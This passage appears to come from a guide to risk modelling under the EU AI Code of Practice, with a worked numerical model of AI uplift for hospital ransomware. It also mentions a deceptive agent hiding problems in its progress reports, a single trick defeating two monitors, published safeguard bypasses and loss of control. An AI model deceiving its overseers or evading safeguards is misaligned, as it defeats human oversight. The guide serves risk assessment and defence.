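The case in the last row has already happened, at Hugging Face in July 2026, and it also needs scenarios under loss of control. The range of actors matters because Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their nine models in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, so a provider that studies only amateurs cannot assume its results hold for states.

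Accidents are easy to leave out of risk scenarios. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malfunctions as a separate category from misuse, but both of METR's scenarios on chemical and biological weapons involve someone who wants to make such a weapon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful, and whether a human, an AI or both cause the harm. Changing one dimension at a time is a quick way to find missing scenarios.

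Chin's own profile of CBRN risk, however, covers only deliberate misuse of a capable model by humans. The Code's definition includes accidents, so a signatory also needs a scenario such as a well-meaning laboratory following a model's mistaken advice about containing a pathogen. A filter for malicious requests would not block the laboratory's request, because it is legitimate.

The provider can then check the set of scenarios against the 37 risk sources in Appendix 1.3. Staff list the sources down the side of a grid and the scenarios across the top, then mark which sources each scenario depends on. The hospital scenario depends on offensive cyber capabilities, autonomy, access to tools, scalability and safeguards that people can bypass, among others, but not on discriminatory bias or collusion between AI systems. If a source has no marks, the provider needs another scenario or a reason for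 leaving the source out.

The Code does not fully map the four specified risks to particular capabilities and propensities, though its definition of loss of control names several as possible causes, such as self-replication and power-seeking. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Act, therefore relied on an expert team to work out a mapping. Another team might draw the links differently, so a provider should record its reasons for the links it draws.

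On the grid, none of METR's 17 scenarios depends on hallucination, bias or poor reliability, so the set leaves out harm that a model causes by mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies adaptive learning, and coordination failures or collusion with other AI systems, as two further sources that are closely relevant to companies that sell agents. Because nearly every scenario involves some planning or tool use, it is easy to mark too many sources as present, so someone who did not write the scenarios should do the marking.

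### Detail and likelihood

Every added detail that could turn out false makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario contains six incidental details and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all six are right is about 26%. Readers still tend to find a detailed scenario more likely than a bare one because they can picture it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

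A detailed scenario can distort an assessment in either direction. Experts who read a vivid scenario may overestimate its probability. A careful analyst may instead multiply the probabilities of all its details and report the tiny result as the overall risk. Suppose a harm can come about in ten independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance per year. The chance that at least one happens is about 5%, but a provider that models only one of them will report 0.5%. Underestimating the risk is the more worrying error, because it favours a company that wants to release its model.

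The remedy is to separate the details that define the scenario from those that only illustrate it. Staff can remove or change a detail and ask whether the harm would still follow. In the hospital scenario, patients would still miss treatment if the group had 15 members instead of ten, so the group's size is only illustrative. Most patients would not miss treatment if nobody locked or disabled the hospitals' systems, so that detail defines the scenario. The estimate should depend only on the defining details. Murray and colleagues apply a similar rule and leave out steps that an attack can succeed without.

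Murray and colleagues also explain that more detail is sometimes useful, because small steps are easier to estimate than large ones and make it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. But a list of specific steps will miss routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for different steps, in which case their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore keep the steps broad for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

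### How many are enough

The Code does not specify how many scenarios a provider should write, and public examples vary. SaferAI has nine for cyber offence alone, while METR has four for cyber offence and two for CBRN. Each extra scenario takes expert time to write, review and model, so a provider cannot keep adding more to be safe.

A practical rule is to stop adding scenarios when the next one would not change any test, safeguard or estimate of severity. By this rule, each of the four specified risks probably needs between five and ten scenarios. A narrower risk, such as non-consensual intimate images, may need only two or three. A single scenario for cyber offence is very unlikely to be enough, because the same tests and safeguards would have to work for criminals, states and the provider's own agents.

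## Choosing a risk modelling method that counts as state of the art

Measure 3.3 requires a provider to model each systemic risk using "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The modelling must build on the scenarios the provider has already developed and take into account at least the information from risk identification and the rest of the analysis. In Zacherl's copy, the measure sets no other requirements and names no methods.

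Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a risk model meets the duties about scenarios and information, but it is much harder to judge whether a method is state of the art. For example, if a scenario has attackers entering hospitals through a supplier, the risk model needs to include a supplier. If tests show that the AI model refuses a disguised request only half the time, the modeller cannot assume that it always refuses.

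### Scenario, model and estimate

A scenario describes one way a harm could happen. A risk model sets out the different routes to that harm and how the steps depend on one another, so staff can see what changes when a safeguard fails or they add one. An estimate gives the resulting probability and severity.

In the ransomware scenario, criminals lock the systems of at least 20 hospitals. A model of this scenario would show that the criminals can get in directly or through a supplier, and that working backups prevent a long outage in both cases. The risk estimate might be in words, such as "unlikely, with very serious harm", or in numbers, such as a percentage likelihood and a number of patients affected.

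Researchers often use "risk modelling" more broadly than the Code does. Touzet and colleagues define it as scenario building and risk estimation together, which the Code splits between Measures 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4. A signatory that cites research on risk modelling should check which of these measures the research supports. Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" only for risks with an adversary, which excludes accidents.

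### Tree diagrams and bow-ties

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. It joins causes with "and" if all of them are necessary and with "or" if any one is enough. For one hospital, it might look like this:

- The hospital loses its main systems for a week if
  - intruders get in with a stolen password OR through a supplier
  - AND nobody detects them in time
  - AND they destroy the backups

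Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has two. Both include missed detection and destroyed backups, but one also includes the stolen password and the other the supplier. Better detection or safer backups would help against both routes, while stronger passwords would help against only one. The method fails when analysts do not know all the causes. It also does not show the order of events, so it leaves out the possibility that attackers who fail with a password may try the supplier next.

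An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event and branches wherever a defence may work or fail. Suppose AI agents start attacking a hospital. If the provider closes their accounts in time, the attack ends. If the provider doesn't, the hospital may still detect the intruders and lose only a few computers. If the hospital misses them, the outage lasts days if its backups work, or weeks if they have been destroyed.

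The tree has four outcomes, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier defences having failed, because attackers who can evade the provider are probably also harder for a hospital to detect. An event tree works less well when events loop back, for example when a hospital expels the attackers and they return by another route.

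A bow-tie diagram shows a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers marked on each side. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left include adversarial testing and limits on computing power, and those on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram makes it easy to assign each barrier to a team, but it can make barriers look more independent than they are. For example, two monitors that run on the same AI model appear as two barriers, although one trick might defeat both.

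Attack trees come from cybersecurity. They resemble fault trees, but the top is an attacker's goal and the branches end in actions the attacker could take, often with a cost for each. Suppose criminals could get a hospital's patient records by bribing an employee for €50,000 or by developing a hacking tool for €200,000. If an AI model cuts the cost of the tool to €5,000, hacking becomes the cheaper route and the hospital needs to strengthen different defences. Attack trees leave out harm that nobody intends, and analysts who rank routes by cost assume that attackers choose sensibly.

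Murray and colleagues summarise a cyberattack study by Rodriguez and colleagues that uses similar reasoning about costs. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real cases of attackers using AI. They asked experts to identify bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps.

### Bayesian networks and systems-theoretic analysis

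A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link each factor to the factors it influences. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. Analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives, such as a test result.

The main advantage is that a network can represent steps that tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. Now suppose that all three depend on the AI model's hacking skill, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if skill is high and 10% if it is low. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

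*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every link takes a lot of work, since five parameters have 10 pairs that could be related and ten parameters have 45. The probability tables grow even faster. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others needs 1,024 rows, too many for experts to fill in carefully. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

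Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding failures of control. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller receives, then ask how each control action could become unsafe. Suppose an employee supervises an AI agent that maintains a database, and the employee can order the agent to stop. The employee might never give the order, give it in the middle of a delicate change, give it too late or withdraw it too soon. In the PocketOS case, any order would probably have come too late.

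Analysts then look for the reasons. The employee may see only a progress report written by the agent, so a mistaken or deceptive agent could hide the problem. This makes STPA useful for loss of control, where the system may fail even if every component works as designed. Its main drawback is that it produces no probabilities. It can also miss anything the analysts leave out of the diagram, such as an employee who routinely approves everything.

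| Method | Risks it suits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Attacks or accidents that affect a well-understood target, such as a power grid | How often each defence or component fails |
| Event tree | Misuse and accidents with a clear start and several layers of defence | How often each defence works after the earlier ones have failed |
| Bow-tie | Risks for which several teams or organisations run the barriers | The barriers and who runs them; numbers are optional |
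| Attack tree | Cyber offence and deliberate CBRN attacks | Attackers' options, skills and costs |
| Bayesian network | Risks in which one factor, such as the model's skill, affects many steps | Conditional probabilities from tests, incidents and experts |
| STPA | Loss of control and accidents with agents | Who controls what, and what they can see |

Analysts can combine these methods. In the nuclear industry, they use event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system involved fails.

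### How researchers have applied these methods to AI

SaferAI's three papers of December 2025 come closest to a complete method. Touzet and colleagues reviewed the classical techniques, existing work on AI, and practice in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that AI researchers mostly build scenarios and estimate risks separately, so they often quantify whatever is easiest to measure rather than the steps that contribute most to the harm.

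Murray and colleagues set out a method that connects the two. It estimates the yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The researchers first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each one would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given score on a test. Experts give a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random combinations from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

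Murray and colleagues' companion study represents its nine cyberattack scenarios as Bayesian networks and uses two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of the results, AI increased the risk across the types of attack, in some scenarios by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them make more attempts or letting less skilled people take part. A provider that models only the chance of success per attempt would miss much of this.

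The figures are hard to check because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. The SaferAI researchers also used language models in place of human experts for some estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe research in which such estimates closely matched those of human experts, but they warn of circularity because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. Murray and colleagues intend the risk modelling method for all four specified risks but do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

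*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) uses broad bands where SaferAI uses distributions. According to Touzet and colleagues, the framework has six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a scale of likelihood bands. Assessors systematically examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and trace paths forwards from these and backwards from possible harms. They also look for harm the system causes because it is bad at something.

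This probably covers more kinds of harm than a few chosen attacks would, though Murray and colleagues note that the number of resulting scenarios can be overwhelming. The framework's suggested formula for likelihood multiplies the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. A provider would need to change the second probability for accidents, which involve no misuse.

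*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, but to model the wider balance between attackers and defenders and assess whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing a release. SaferAI instead models individual attacks step by step, which helps show where a safeguard would do the most good.

A signatory must both choose safeguards and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues report a growing consensus among the 22 experts at their workshop that the field needs several models rather than one. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which safeguard reduces it most, and the signatory could then choose that safeguard with some confidence. If the models also disagree about the safeguard, the signatory has learned which assumption to investigate.

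### Does the standard require numbers?

The Code sets its standard at the forefront of the field, beyond best practice, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on where that forefront is for risk modelling. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the Act nor the Code sets out how to settle competing claims.

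Industries that manage rare disasters provide the first argument for requiring quantitative models. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees and event trees to estimate the likelihood and harm of nuclear accidents. The Three Mile Island accident four years later involved several interacting equipment failures and human errors. Fault trees and event trees were well suited to predicting such a sequence, while the older approach of testing a plant against a few fixed accidents had struggled to do so. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. It could not enforce such a limit if companies described their risks only as "low" or "significant".

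Mistakes are also easier to see when predictions are numerical. If a provider predicts that its model will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage does not change, the prediction was clearly wrong. Quantitative models arguably fit the legal definition of "state of the art" well. Researchers have published them and applied them to AI, which puts them at the forefront of research, and they go beyond common practice because developers' own frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds.

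The opposing argument is that AI lacks what makes these methods work elsewhere. Engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor's pumps and valves fail and measure how often they do. A general-purpose model has no such list, and Jackson and colleagues describe problems with each source of data:

- Benchmarks show whether a capability exists but not how often people will use it to cause harm.
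- Incident records rarely show how much AI contributed to an attack.
- Attacks without AI are becoming harder to find, so modellers are losing the baseline they need for measuring uplift.
- Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce.

The catastrophes that matter most have not happened, so nobody can check a whole risk model against them. In some cases, small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse the model's conclusions. More detail can then make the model worse, because it adds parameters that nobody can estimate well. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but a provider that treats it as the full risk could release an AI model it should have held back.

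Practice in other industries does not clearly support either side. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. It does not base this certification on probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them.

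Verification is also one of three criteria that Eder and colleagues propose for the state of the art. A method must be technically feasible, balance effectiveness and burden well, and be open to independent scrutiny. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, explains that wider expert opinion, not acceptance by providers, should decide what qualifies. On these criteria, a developer's secret formula would do badly even if it produced precise probabilities, and a well-documented STPA that outside experts had examined could do better.

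The Code's wording also weighs against a general duty to quantify. Its glossary describes risk modelling as specifying pathways, which does not require numbers, and Measure 3.4 allows estimates of probability and severity to be qualitative. It would be odd if Measure 3.3 required numbers that a provider could then leave out of its estimate. However, Measure 3.4 requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so a provider needs a sound method to support even a qualitative rating such as "moderate".

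What counts as state of the art probably depends on the risk. Cyber offence has published quantitative methods and some incident data, so a provider that uses no numbers should have to explain why. For loss of control, STPA combined with broad likelihood bands is easier to defend than a precise percentage. In either case, a risk model has to show how the capability leads to harm, which a list of capability thresholds does not do.

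*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems by whether experts disagree about the science, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply what experts agree on. These categories help in judging a provider's reasons for its choice of method. A provider can reasonably choose between rival methods where the science is unsettled, but it has a much weaker case for ignoring an agreed practice because its competitors do too.

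### Justifying the choice

Nobody has published a definitive list of methods, so a signatory has to justify its choice. Under Measure 10.1, it has to keep a record of that justification in case the AI Office asks for it. The signatory reports the modelling results in its Model Report, along with explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model (Measure 7.3).

The Code does not specify what a justification should contain. For the hospital scenario, a useful one might read:

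> We used an event tree to lay out the attack and a Bayesian network to link the steps that depend on the AI model's hacking skill. We rejected a simple fault tree because it would have treated those steps as independent. Two outside specialists reviewed the structure. We based the chance that an attacker enters through a supplier on five experts' judgement. Doubling or halving that chance changed the estimated harm but not our ranking of safeguards. We will revise the risk model if tests show that the AI model can find and destroy backups without human help.

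An outsider can question every sentence of this. They could not check a claim like "We used industry-leading threat modelling", and if "industry-leading" means only that other providers do the same, the claim describes best practice rather than the state of the art.

Sensitivity analysis, as in the example, checks how the result changes when an input changes. It shows which inputs deserve more research, but it cannot show that the model is right. Experiments can test individual steps in the model, though no trial can test the whole path to an epidemic. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI succeeded only about a fifth as often as forecasters had expected. A provider that had used the forecast in a risk model could have corrected that step.

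Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also recommended keeping a running list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the modellers' confidence in it. A signatory could use the same list when it explains in its Model Report what would undermine its case for acceptable risk. For instance, if the case assumes that criminals cannot get the model without its safeguards, a leak of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) should trigger a new assessment immediately, even if the last one was recent.

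## A worked model of a misuse risk, with numbers

A provider can turn the hospital ransomware scenario into a calculation with six inputs: the number of criminal groups, the number of campaigns each runs in a year, a campaign's chance of getting through each of three stages, and the damage if it succeeds. These match the four factors in Murray and colleagues' method. All the hospital figures below are invented.

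The three stages are entry into a hospital's network, spread to its main systems, and disruption, meaning the hospital cannot restore those systems quickly. The chance of success at each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so the provider can multiply the three chances.

| Input or result (all invented) | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
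| Campaigns per group per year | 4 | 8 |
| Campaigns per year | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of entry | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of spread | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disruption | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Successful attacks per year | 12 | 40 |
| Average damage per attack | €5 million | €5 million |
| Damage per year | €60 million | €200 million |

The uplift is the difference between the last two figures, €140 million a year. Nobody can observe it directly, because criminals either have the AI model or they don't. It has to be calculated from both columns, so an error in either one carries over into the uplift.

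The provider can also run the same calculation with deaths instead of euros. At an invented average of one death for every two successful attacks, yearly deaths rise from 6 to 20.

### Where the uplift comes from

Damage rises about 3.3-fold because there are twice as many campaigns and each is 1.67 times as likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues call the first effect volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift. They also describe target uplift, where AI lets attackers reach larger or better-defended victims. The example leaves out target uplift by keeping the damage per attack at €5 million.

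Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on it:

| Change to the "with" column (all invented) | Attacks per year | Damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | €200 million | €140 million |
| Campaigns stay at 200 | 20 | €100 million | €40 million |
| Chance of success stays at 0.06 | 24 | €120 million | €60 million |
| Chance of disruption rises to 0.6 | 48 | €240 million | €180 million |

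If the number of attempts stays the same as before, the uplift falls by €100 million, which is more than it falls if the chance of success stays the same. The number of attempts therefore matters most here. It is also the hardest input to measure, because evaluators can test whether an AI agent gets into a network but not how many campaigns criminals will run.

Expert judgement doesn't fill this gap well. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs for one of their scenarios, and the answers varied far more for quantities, such as attempts per year, than for probabilities. Language models used in place of experts often gave lower uplift estimates for the quantities than the human experts did. A provider that relies on language models for these estimates could therefore underestimate the input that matters most.

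The last row of the table tests the assumption that AI does not help with disruption. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that it might, since "impact", the stage at which attackers do the damage, was one of the three stages with the most uplift. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, so their results justify testing the assumption but not copying their numbers into the model.

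### From a test score to an input

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows what an evaluation can contribute. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline is well below the median of 15.4 hours.

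Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that the model always succeeds, even on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

A bigger problem is deciding which input the score belongs to. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the set-up in enough detail to compare it with the three stages:

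- **Entry:** The agents started with access to the network, though without passwords for it. A mistake in the router's settings then let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore gives little evidence about entry.
- **Spread:** The agents had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. They did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which is good evidence about spread.
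- **Disruption:** The agents only had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). They did not have to lock any files or destroy backups, so the test gives no direct evidence about disruption.

Even for spread, the provider should not simply replace 0.5 with 1, which would double the estimated yearly damage to €400 million. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. A real hospital may have staff who notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines.

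The provider could split the input into two probabilities. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of taking over a typical hospital network if nobody intervenes, and the chance that nobody intervenes in time is 0.55. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 0.5. The test provides evidence about the first figure, but evidence about the second has to come from hospitals' records, security exercises or experts.

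Other differences are harder to adjust for. AISI switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons and used software without the latest patches, which made the attack easier. But many hospitals have old equipment and forgotten accounts that a newly built test network lacks. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve its results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help human attackers such as a criminal group, which the provider needs to know.

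The Code requires this kind of comparison. In Zacherl's copy of the Code, evaluations need "external validity", meaning that testers have calibrated them well enough for the results to represent behaviour outside the test. Evaluators may show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world.

Scores also depend on the choice of test. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in another cyber test suite. Neither score is the chance of taking over a hospital. Scores depend on spending too. On an earlier simulated network, AISI found that models kept making progress as it let them process more text, up to the largest budgets it tried. A provider should record the budget beside each score and ask whether criminals could afford more.

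GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Zorz, so the scenario's gang, with up to €1 million, could probably pay for thousands of runs. It wouldn't necessarily launch thousands of campaigns, because its members would still have to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money. But computing costs are unlikely to keep attempts at four per group.

### Checking the inputs against recent attacks

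Attack data from autumn 2026 support a rise in attempts. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A provider that relied on the September evidence and kept campaigns at 200 would have put the uplift at €40 million, and would have had good reason to reconsider that estimate two months later.

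Such a change could also require an updated Model Report if the increase from €40 million to €140 million took the risk past the provider's limit for acceptable damage.

The NCSC found attackers using AI agents to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and at greater scale, which fits the structure of the example fairly well. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. Both support giving each group more campaigns, but not the exact figure of eight, because the NCSC gave no counts and its warning covered many sectors.

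The same evidence complicates the "without" column. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought model access from illegal resellers. If open models alone raised the yearly total to 300 campaigns, each with a 0.08 chance of success, there would be 24 successful attacks and €120 million of damage. The provider's model would then add €80 million to the damage criminals can do with open models, and €140 million to the damage they can do without AI. The provider should report both figures. It should count attacks through resold access to its own model in the "with" column, because its security measures could have prevented them.

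An open-model baseline needs regular updates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so today's frontier abilities could become part of the baseline within a year.

A better check would be to predict the number of successful hospital attacks and compare it with the number authorities record. If the risk model predicts 40 and authorities record 15, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But if hospitals report only half of attacks, the expected number of recorded attacks is 20, and a count of 15 or lower would occur by chance in about one year in six. The provider therefore needs an estimate of the reporting rate before it can tell whether its risk model is wrong.

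### Replacing single values with ranges

The inputs so far look more certain than they are. A provider can replace each with a middle value and a range that it is 90% confident contains the true value:

| Input with the AI model (all invented) | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 400 | 200 to 800 |
| Chance of entry | 0.4 | 0.27 to 0.6 |
| Chance of spread | 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
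| Chance of disruption | 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| Average damage per attack | €5 million | €1.7 million to €15 million |

Multiplying the low ends of all five inputs gives €10 million a year, and multiplying the high ends gives about €4 billion. That range is too wide to be useful, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. A computer picks a random value for each input, with values near the middle coming up more often, and multiplies these values to get one possible figure for yearly damage. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the results. Suppose each input follows a lognormal distribution, so that it is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it. The middle result is then still €200 million, but 90% of results fall between about €46 million and €880 million.

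The average result, about €300 million, is higher than the middle result because a run can land far more than €200 million above the middle result but no more than €200 million below it. If the provider had set a limit of €500 million, the middle result would be under it, but about 15% of runs would exceed it. The provider could build in the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires by comparing the limit with a high result, such as the one that only 5% of runs exceed.

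To find the uplift, the computer has to calculate damage with and without the AI model in each run, using the same damage per attack for both. Otherwise it might compare less damaging attacks in one case with more damaging attacks in the other and report a difference that has nothing to do with AI.

The damage per attack accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in the yearly total, but it does not affect the 3.3-fold increase because it is the same in both columns. A provider should therefore study hospitals' losses to judge whether total damage is acceptable, and study attempted attacks to judge how much its AI model changes the risk.

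### Linked steps and very large attacks

The simulation so far draws each input independently, although the three probabilities of success all depend partly on the AI agent's hacking skill. If the three are perfectly correlated, the 90% range widens to roughly €34 million to €1.2 billion and the mean rises to about €360 million. The median stays at €200 million, so a provider that reports only the median would miss the difference.

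Damage also varies from one attack to the next. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 each disable one hospital and cost €3 million, while the hundredth goes through a supplier, disables more than 20 hospitals and costs €203 million. The average is still €5 million. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed because rare, extreme cases make up a large part of the total.

The original scenario describes the rare supplier attack. The chance that at least one successful attack in a year is of this kind is about 11% if there are 12 successful attacks, and about 33% if there are 40. These probabilities are probably more useful to the AI Office than the average damage, since they describe the systemic event itself.

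Heavy tails make past data misleading. A provider that looked at 12 earlier attacks would have an 89% chance of finding no supplier attack. If it found none, it would estimate the average damage at €3 million. Target uplift would also matter much more than it appears to in the first table. If AI raised the share of supplier attacks from 1% to 2%, the average damage per attack would be €7 million and the yearly total €280 million, even if the number of successful attacks stayed the same.

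### With and without safeguards

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safety and security mitigations in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out its best performance. The €200 million figure is for the fully elicited model. The Zero Energy results belong on the same side of the comparison, because *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

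Suppose safeguards keep 35 of the 50 groups from getting any useful help. Those groups run 140 campaigns, each with a 0.06 chance of success, and the other 15 run 120 campaigns, each with a 0.10 chance. Together they carry out about 20 successful attacks a year and cause €102 million of damage. The safeguards cut the uplift from €140 million to €42 million.

A refusal rate does not measure how many groups the safeguards stop. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not mean that safeguards remove 91.5% of the uplift. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a group that tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But an intrusion needs many successful requests, and the provider may close the group's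 account before it finishes. Testers can get a better estimate by having skilled people attempt a whole attack against the protected product.

Safeguards can also fail against every group at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone publishes a reliable trick for getting past the safeguards, and that otherwise the safeguards stop all 50 groups. Average damage is again €102 million, but the yearly figure is now either €60 million if the safeguards hold or €200 million if they fail. The provider needs a plan for when the trick appears, such as restricting access until it has fixed the problem.

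### A catastrophe with no base rate

The provider has no list of past deliberate epidemics from which to estimate a yearly rate, but it can divide the path to one into steps. In this invented example, five groups seriously try to cause an epidemic each year. Without the AI model, each has a 0.01 chance of making a suitable pathogen and, if it does, a 0.05 chance of releasing it effectively. The yearly probability of an epidemic is then about 0.25%, close to the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave without any assumption about AI. If the AI model raises the chance of making the pathogen to 0.03, the yearly probability rises to about 0.75%.

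At an average of 200,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,500 a year. But that average is hard to defend. If one epidemic in 100 killed 20 million people, the average would be 200,000 even if the other 99 killed no one. The provider should therefore report the probability of an epidemic and a range of possible death tolls, as well as the expected deaths.

The uncertainty is also much greater than for ransomware. If the provider can estimate the number of groups and the two chances only to within a factor of five in either direction, the 90% range for the yearly probability with the AI model is about 0.05% to 11%. Experience will not narrow this range quickly. Ten years without an epidemic would be 98% likely at a yearly probability of 0.25% and 93% likely at 0.75%, so such a decade would provide almost no evidence about whether the AI model had tripled the risk.

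The relative increase is easier to study than the absolute risk. In this example, the number of groups and the chance of effective release are the same in both cases, so the risk triples whatever their values. The provider can therefore concentrate its research on how much the AI model helps people make the pathogen. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which suggests a large effect. The Active Site trial found no clear benefit for novices with models from mid-2025, which suggests a small effect for that group and those models. A sensible range would therefore include both no increase and, for trained biologists using newer models, increases well above threefold.

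The provider cannot decide whether the risk is acceptable from a threefold increase alone, because tripling a one-in-a-million risk is very different from tripling a 1% risk. It still has to use experts' estimates of the absolute probability and leave a wider safety margin than for ransomware.

Accidents need a separate calculation. The provider would start with the number of laboratories that use the AI model for dangerous work, then estimate how often they follow wrong advice, how often that advice causes a leak, and how often a leak starts an epidemic. More accurate answers about containment could reduce this risk.

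## Modelling loss of control and mass manipulation

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal. The ransomware model worked because the provider could count criminal groups, guess what they could afford and trace their path through a hospital's defences. In loss of control, the AI model itself takes the harmful action, often while doing a task someone gave it, so there are no groups to count. Mass manipulation may well involve an attacker, but the harm consists of small changes in what millions of people believe, which few of them will notice, rather than a single event at the end of a path.

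Both risks therefore need a different starting number. For loss of control it is the number of runs, and for manipulation it is the number of people the model reaches. A run is one task that one copy of the model carries out.

### Five links

A loss-of-control model can follow a chain of five links, each drawing on sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 of Zacherl's copy of the Code.

| Link | What has to be true | Sources on the Code's list |
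|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can do the harmful thing | Operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replication, automating AI research |
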